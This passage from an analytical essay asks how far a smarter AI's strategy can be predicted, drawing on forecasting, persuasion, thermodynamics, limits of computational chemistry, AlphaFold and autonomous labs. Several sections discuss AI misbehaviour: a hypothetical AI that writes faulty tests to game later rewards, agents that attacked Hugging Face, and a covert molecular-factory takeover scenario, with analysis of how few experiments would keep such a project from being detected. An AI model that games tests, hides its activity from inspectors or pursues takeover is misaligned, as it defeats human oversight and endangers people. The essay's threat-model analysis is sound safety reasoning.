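The questions may have differed in difficulty from year to year, so the superforecasters' improvement may not be entirely due to skill. But they also predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. Sotala argues that they can't have done this by considering vastly more information, because some of them spent only a few hours a day on many different questions. He concludes that a modest improvement in reasoning can let people forecast much further ahead.

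This doesn't contradict Barak and Edelman, who also cite Tetlock. Tetlock advises forecasters to avoid questions that a rule of thumb can answer and questions that nobody can answer, and to work on those in between, where effort helps most. Even 300 days is less than a year, and in an earlier study of long-term political forecasts, Tetlock found that highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein took this to mean that the task was impossible. They noted that the history of the 20th century would have been very different if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female, and asked how anyone could have predicted it.

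But experts' failure at a task doesn't prove that it is impossible for everyone. Sotala points out that weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until scientists developed modern meteorology. He thinks AI systems could make other subjects more predictable because they can keep track of more causes at once than people can. According to Klein, when people imagine how a situation will develop, they can usually handle only about three causes and six steps.

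Klein gives the example of a professor who used inflation, unemployment and exchange rates to predict how Poland's economy would change after communism. The professor expected unemployment to rise from less than 1% to perhaps 10%. It rose more slowly, probably because the government closed fewer unproductive factories than it had promised. A larger model could have included the government's caution, but, as with the air conditioner, more computing power helps only after someone has thought of the relevant fact.

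Sotala agrees that no AI system could make a single plan for every possibility. He expects a superhuman system to win by adapting faster than its opponents, as a chess expert does against a novice. It might fail to predict a shock such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, yet predict better than anyone else how governments would respond afterwards. Correcting the pinball after every bounce gives the same advantage. The value of fast adaptation also weakens the case for a human chief executive with AI advisers, because a company that has to wait for a person to approve each correction will react more slowly.

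### Persuasion

A chief executive also has to win over customers, employees and investors. Barak and Edelman doubt that greater intelligence would help an AI system much with this. They write that being smarter helps little when trying to talk a dog into giving up a bone or a child into giving up a toy.

These are poor comparisons for persuading adults, because an investor can understand an argument or a promise and a dog can't. Even with the dog, a person who knows what it likes can offer meat in exchange for the bone. A more intelligent agent may similarly be better at finding out what people want.

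AI Impacts also suspects that the limit on persuasion is fairly low, partly because chaos in the brain may make it impossible to test sentences on a simulated listener. It suggests checking this view by looking at how well people can brainwash one another, but had not yet done so.

A company rarely needs to control one particular person, however. Suppose a million people see an advertisement and 1% of them buy the product. A better advertisement that raises this to 2% doubles sales from 10,000 to 20,000, and the company doesn't have to know which people will change their minds. So chaos in individual brains does little to protect people from an AI system that tests messages on large groups and keeps the ones that work.

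Such a system could also adapt its messages to different kinds of people. Sotala cites research in which a computer model based on people's Facebook "likes" predicted their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends did. Knowing someone's personality helps in choosing what to say to them, though it doesn't guarantee that the message will persuade them.

### Goals that outlast a task

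Barak and Edelman also thought that training on short tasks would be unlikely to produce systems with long-term goals. They imagined an AI programmer that writes both software and the tests for its own future work. It could write a faulty test, accepting a low reward now to earn high rewards on later tasks. They considered this worry unfounded because training had rewarded the system for each task separately, never for the total.

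The agents that attacked Hugging Face give some reason for doubt, because some of them put the group's projects ahead of their own tasks. Their behaviour differs somewhat from Barak and Edelman's example, since they were helping one another and their projects lasted only days, far less than a corporate strategy. But an observer who expected each agent to care only about its own score would have predicted the wrong method, even though no agent needed a long-range forecast to use it.

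## Energy, materials and molecular machines: what physics and experiments rule out

Bounds based on physics may be firmer than anything an observer can say about a smarter agent's corporate strategy. Engineers have a reliable theory of energy and heat, and the agent has to obey the same laws, but nobody has a reliable theory of how a company's customers and rivals will behave. Chemistry and materials science are harder to bound, because scientists know the equation that describes electrons but usually can't solve it.

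### Energy from familiar sources

Sanders argues in *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* that any agent that wants to affect the world will need an energy industry, with few sources to choose from. Sunlight drives solar panels, wind and rivers, and fossil fuels are sunlight that plants stored long ago. The Earth supplies geothermal heat and nuclear fuel, and the Moon raises the tides. The agent must then move the energy to where it is needed, probably as fuel, electricity or light. Sanders expects it to build branching networks like today's grids and pipelines, because large installations tend to be cheaper. It might succeed with fusion or wireless power where people have failed, but he suspects that people will have considered whatever it builds.

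Someone who made the same forecast in 1890 would have been right that energy is conserved but would have left nuclear energy off the list of sources, because nobody had yet discovered radioactivity. Physicists know far more today, so a missing source is less likely, but Sanders's list, unlike the conservation law, still depends on their having found every source that matters.

Sanders doesn't think intelligence alone would produce a fusion plant. He expects a superintelligence to begin with known ways of confining plasma, the hot charged gas where fusion happens, and to run simulations that are better than ours but still imperfect. It would then choose experiments to learn how to improve the design. An observer could watch for those experiments but would still have little idea what the finished plant would look like.

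### Pipes and cables

Defenders of Vingean unpredictability also expect to recognise some of a smarter agent's work. They imagine a giant alien machine whose purpose nobody knows. If it contained hard metal pipes, an engineer could guess its builders wanted something that keeps its shape. Superconducting cables would suggest they wanted to move electricity without losing any. Such guesses are possible because of instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to need the same things to reach them, such as energy.

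Recognising a machine is easier than predicting it, just as grandmasters could explain AlphaZero's moves more easily than they could foresee them. But an observer who lacks the relevant facts may not recognise it, as in the air conditioner example. Instrumental convergence supports the forecast that an agent will gather and move energy, but an observer needs physics to say anything about how it will do so.

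### What the Carnot limit fixes

A heat engine takes in heat at a high temperature, turns part of it into work and gives off the rest at a lower temperature. The second law of thermodynamics limits the share it can turn into work. Suppose that an engine takes in 900 megajoules of heat at 900 K (627 °C) and gives off its waste heat at 300 K (27 °C):

1. Heat divided by absolute temperature measures the entropy that moves with the heat. The hot source loses 900/900, or 1 megajoule per kelvin.
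2. Total entropy can't fall, so the cold surroundings must gain at least as much. At 300 K, this takes at least 300 megajoules of waste heat.
3. At most 600 megajoules are left over as work.

The best possible efficiency is therefore

1 − T(cold)/T(hot) = 1 − 300/900 ≈ 67%.

If an existing engine achieves 45% efficiency between these temperatures, no agent can get more than about 1.5 times as much work from the same heat, and the observer can be sure of this without knowing anything about the agent.

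The limit leaves the design almost completely open. The engine could use steam, helium or carbon dioxide, and it could have pistons or turbines. An engine reaches 67% only if it runs infinitely slowly, so every useful engine falls short by an amount that depends on its design.

An agent can also change the conditions. Raising the hot side to 1,500 K raises the limit to 80%. A fuel cell makes electricity from fuel without first turning the fuel's energy into heat, so the formula doesn't apply to it. Someone who predicted that no agent would get more than 67% of the energy out of a fuel could easily be wrong, even though the law is right.

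### Why exact chemistry is out of reach

The blogger titotal, who played Stockfish at odds, works in computational physics and derives a different kind of limit from that field. Most of a material's properties depend on how its electrons behave, which the Schrödinger equation describes. But every electron repels every other, so a computer can't treat them one at a time and has to store a number for every combination of their positions.

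Suppose that we divide space into 10 points in each of three directions. One electron then has 1,000 possible positions, and N electrons have 1,000ᴺ combinations. Table salt has 28 electrons for each pair of atoms, so even one pair requires

1,000²⁸ = 10⁸⁴ numbers,

which is more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. Thermodynamics also sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of computer memory, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Erasing 10⁸⁴ bits would take more than ten billion billion times the energy that the Sun will give off in its lifetime. No agent will do this calculation by brute force on an ordinary computer, however clever it is. Quantum computers might avoid the problem in some cases, and titotal considers them a promising but immature technology.

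Physicists get round the difficulty with approximations. The most popular is density functional theory (DFT), which tracks only how densely electrons fill each point in space. On the same grid, this takes 1,000 numbers, however many electrons there are. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, explain that DFT would be exact if it had the exact form of one term, which accounts for the quantum interactions between electrons. That form is unknown, so scientists choose from hundreds of approximations. *Molecular Implementation of the Machine-Learned Skala Exchange-Correlation Functional in CP2K through GauXC* (2026) calls this term "the principal uncontrolled approximation" in practical simulations.

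titotal's main example is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material can't have. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs. The simplest version of DFT, known as LDA, often gets band gaps wrong by a factor of two or more. A better method, GW, was still off by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide in a comparison that titotal cites. It also becomes very slow for large systems. The table shows titotal's rough estimates for a 128-core computer.

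| Electrons in the calculation | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 16 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

titotal concludes that no current method can guarantee an answer within 1% for an arbitrary material in any practical amount of time. Even an exact method would describe only an ideal crystal. A real block of silicon has impurities, and someone has to measure them.

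### Trials and the traces they leave

titotal used this argument against a scenario of Yudkowsky's, in which an AI system designs proteins that assemble into a microscopic factory, which then builds weapons that kill everyone at once. To work in secret, the plan has to succeed almost at the first attempt. titotal divides it into five steps and puts the chance that at least one of them can't succeed without substantial experiments at more than 99%. This is a personal estimate, and titotal adds that it doesn't show that an AI takeover is impossible.

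An agent that has to experiment needs a laboratory, staff and a cover story. Each experiment takes time, and each failure gives someone a chance to notice the agent's activity. For this reason, titotal suggests monitoring for experiments by AI systems.

The number of experiments depends on how good the agent's simulations are. Suppose that one in 1,000 possible designs works and that each laboratory trial carries a 2% chance of discovery. The agent simulates every design and tests only those that pass. The simulation passes 90% of the designs that work and some that don't.

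| Share of bad designs that pass the simulation | Average trials until one works | Chance of discovery by then |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no simulation) | 1,000 | 95% |
| 5% | 57 | 54% |
| 0.1% | 2.1 | 4% |
| 0.001% | 1.01 | 2% |

Even a crude simulation eliminates most of the trials, which is why materials scientists use DFT to screen candidates despite its errors. A much more accurate simulation would eliminate enough of them to make the project hard to detect. So titotal's conclusion depends less on whether perfect simulation is possible than on how far an agent could improve on today's approximations. Luise and colleagues report that current screening often sends too many candidates to the laboratory, where a large fraction fail.

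### Ways round a hard calculation

titotal also discusses an AI system that chats with an employee for a week and then has to guess their password at the first attempt. If the password is the name of a childhood cat that somebody outside the family chose, the conversation contains almost no information about it, and more computing power won't help. A commenter replied that computer systems are full of security flaws, so the AI could get in without the password. In the commenter's view, proving that a task is intractable in one model only shows that the agent must do something the model leaves out.

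titotal agreed that hacking was the smarter method, but objected to using this reply against every limit. Suppose that someone proposes a plan, a physicist shows that it can't work, and the first person answers that a superintelligence would think of another. No evidence could ever count against such a claim. This is a fair complaint about the burden of proof. Still, refuting one plan gives a bound on that plan only.

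Other commenters questioned how much an agent needs to calculate. One pointed out that a problem can be intractable in general but easy in a particular case. An agent designing a reliable machine doesn't have to predict the properties of arbitrary materials, because it can choose ones that its approximations handle well. Another commenter observed that people expect Magnus Carlsen to beat an amateur without expecting him to play perfect chess. An agent likewise needs only calculations good enough for its purpose.

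Living cells show that molecular machines are possible, since they build copies of themselves from simple chemicals. A commenter on Sanders's post wrote that "life itself is built out of nanotech" and asked why an agent that wanted paperclips would stick to ordinary factories. But cells evolved through billions of years of trial and error, so they don't show that anyone could design such a machine without experiments. They also don't show that machines very different from cells would work. An agent that modified existing cells would probably need fewer trials than one that started from nothing, because the cells already work.

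### The shortcut to protein structures

Proteins are long chains that fold into shapes, which largely determine what they do. Calculating the folding exactly is as hopeless as calculating band gaps exactly. Yudkowsky says critics of his scenario used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict protein structures without planet-sized computers. He says they asked this less often after AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts many of these structures well on ordinary hardware.

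AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure without simulating how it folds. It learned from a large collection of structures that biologists had already measured, and it compares each protein with related ones. The critics had shown that simulating folding was too slow, and they mistook this for a limit on predicting structures by any method. Anyone who relied on that limit to forecast what a smarter agent could do would have been wrong.

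The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* that for many systems, the only general way to find out what will happen is to follow the rules step by step. A commenter on Sanders's post cited this idea, which Wolfram calls computational irreducibility, as a reason why an AI system might have to run the whole calculation. But Wolfram also argues that every such system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", regularities that let brains and scientists jump ahead. We can't tell from his argument where these pockets are, or whether any of them would answer the question an agent cares about.

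AlphaFold also has limits that support titotal's side. It learned from many experiments that biologists had to do first, although an agent that can read the published data doesn't have to repeat them. A commenter noted that its use of related proteins may make it less reliable for artificial ones, which have no evolutionary relatives. titotal put its accuracy at around 90% rather than 99.9%, without specifying a measure. A designer who knows a protein's shape still has to work out how it will interact with everything around it. If a molecular machine had to respond to electrical signals, its designer would need to know its electrical properties, which again depend on the electrons.

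### Machine learning and the missing term

When titotal wrote, most colleagues doubted that machine learning would do for band gaps what AlphaFold had done for proteins. One commenter thought band gaps were harder because they are inherently a quantum effect, while proteins can be modelled roughly as balls joined by springs. Machine learning has since made some progress with electrons in molecules.

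Luise and colleagues at Microsoft trained a neural network called Skala to estimate the missing term in DFT. They used about 400,000 energy differences and calculated most of them with slower, more accurate methods instead of taking new laboratory measurements.

The table gives average errors in kilocalories per mole, a standard unit of chemical energy. Chemists usually want errors below about 1. The table compares Skala with the best widely used hybrid functional, a slower type of method. When the number of electrons doubles, a hybrid calculation takes about 16 times as long and a Skala calculation about 8 times as long.

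| Test | Skala | Best hybrid overall |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 groups of tests, weighted | 2.80 | 3.23 |
| Breaking up artificial molecules | 2.57 | 14.52 |
| Energy barriers of various reactions | 1.75 | 1.33 |
| Reactions in which electrons wrongly repel themselves | 12.68 | 10.75 |

Skala performed better overall and with less computation, but its performance is uneven. On another test, which measures the energy needed to separate small molecules into atoms, its error was 1.23, or 0.92 without a group of especially difficult molecules, which is close to the accuracy chemists want.

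The speed of a reaction depends exponentially on its energy barrier, so a small error in the barrier can cause a large error in the predicted speed. At room temperature, an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole changes the predicted speed by a factor of about 5. Skala's average barrier error of 1.75 kilocalories per mole corresponds to a factor of about 19. A chemist can use these predictions to reject hopeless reactions, but not to time a chain of reactions precisely.

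These tests cover molecules made mostly of common elements, so they don't settle titotal's question about band gaps in crystals. Skala was also trained mainly on molecules in their lowest-energy state. *Beyond the Ground State* (2026) examines how accurately Skala predicts excitation energies, which determine the light a molecule absorbs. titotal was right that exact calculation would remain impractical, but approximations have improved enough that today's errors are a poor guide to what a smarter agent could achieve.

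### Laboratories that run themselves

An agent that has to experiment can use robots to do so faster. For example, robots at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's A-Lab make inorganic powders by mixing and heating ingredients. According to *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, the lab combines calculated properties with recipes from the scientific literature, then uses each result to choose the next attempt.

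The team first reported that the laboratory had produced 41 new compounds in 58 attempts over 17 days, a 71% success rate. According to Chemistry World, a later critique concluded that none was new. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that readers could misinterpret the original claims of novelty, and respond to doubts about whether X-ray measurements had identified the compounds unambiguously. In *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the corrected result as 36 of 57 targets, or 63%, with four earlier successes now inconclusive.

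The correction shows why fast experiments don't always produce knowledge quickly. If two structures give nearly the same X-ray pattern, even a more intelligent analyst can't tell them apart from the pattern alone. Xu and colleagues note that an unexpected reading may come from the sample, a drifting instrument or the measurement itself. *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026) describes a later A-Lab run of 1,035 samples. The robots failed to recover 26 of them as powder, and human experts still checked the software's identifications.

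*Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a related laboratory, built for materials that air would damage. Agents based on GPT-5 looked for solids that conduct lithium ions well, which could be useful in batteries. One agent investigated odd results, while others looked for patterns and applied them to new combinations of elements. The laboratory made 352 samples. A sample counted as a success if it was pure and conductive enough, and the success rate rose from 1.33% in the first 75 samples the agents proposed to 5.33% in the last 75.

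Those percentages represent one success and four successes. If the agents had learned nothing and the five successes had been split at random between the two groups, the last group would have had four or more of them 18% of the time, so the improvement is encouraging but uncertain.

Most of the waiting was for the furnaces. Heating took 21 hours on average, and two furnaces could hold up to six samples each, so the laboratory could heat at most about 14 samples a day. The whole campaign needed at least 26 days of heating. A model that ran a hundred times faster would not have shortened that time, though a smarter one might have succeeded with fewer samples.

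An observer could predict some of the agents' choices exactly. For the agents that looked for patterns, the software always set the temperature at three quarters of the ingredients' average melting point, so anyone who knew this rule and the recipe could calculate the temperature in advance. The recipe was much harder to predict, because it depended on the results of earlier samples.

### How long each bottleneck is likely to hold

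In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggests comparing such obstacles by asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a particular task and over what period. He borrows from economics the idea that adding more of one input stops helping when another runs short. For example, an air force with too few planes gains little from more pilots.

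Suppose a research project takes 1,000 days, with 600 days of thinking and 400 days of waiting for experiments. An agent that thinks 100 times faster finishes in 406 days, only about 2.5 times sooner. If it also plans so well that it needs a quarter as many experiments, it finishes in 106 days, more than nine times sooner. Experiments take up 400 of the 406 days in the first case, so the agent gains far more by reducing the number of experiments than by thinking even faster.

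Amodei lists five factors that limit what intelligence can do, and thinks a smart agent will gradually find ways around most of them. He doesn't say when, but evidence from chemistry and laboratories suggests rough answers.

| Bottleneck | Example | How long it is likely to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Physical law | The Carnot limit | Permanently, if physicists have the law right |
| Speed of the physical world | A 21-hour heating cycle | Years or longer when each experiment depends on the last; less when many can run at once |
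| Complexity | Chaotic systems; exact calculations for many electrons | Permanently for long, detailed forecasts of chaos; otherwise until someone finds a shortcut |
| Missing data | What happens inside a furnace | Until someone makes the measurement, which may take months or decades |
| Human rules | Approval for clinical trials | As long as people enforce them and the agent can't evade them |

Missing data can be the easiest of these to fix. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the A-Lab is installing a furnace that will monitor reactions as they happen. Until now, researchers have known only what went in and what came out. But some data require huge machines. Amodei notes that particle physicists have too few measurements to choose between their many theories, and a superintelligence might do little better until someone built a larger accelerator.

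It is hardest to predict how long complexity will remain a limit, because a shortcut can appear suddenly, as it did for protein structures. Sometimes the necessary facts are already known. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei takes this as evidence that better thinking could speed up such discoveries at least tenfold. If so, an observer who assumes that every new method must wait for new experiments will sometimes be surprised.

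Rules and physical delays can hold up the use of a discovery for many years. The *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) estimates that a laboratory discovery usually takes 10 to 20 years to become a commercial product. An agent that respects the law has to wait for safety trials even if it already knows how they will turn out. Amodei expects an AI system that shares human values to respect the law, but an observer can't assume that a system without those values will. Rules constrain such a system only where people would notice a violation and stop it. Laboratory inspections could easily miss an agent that needed only two trials, though they would probably catch one that needed a thousand.
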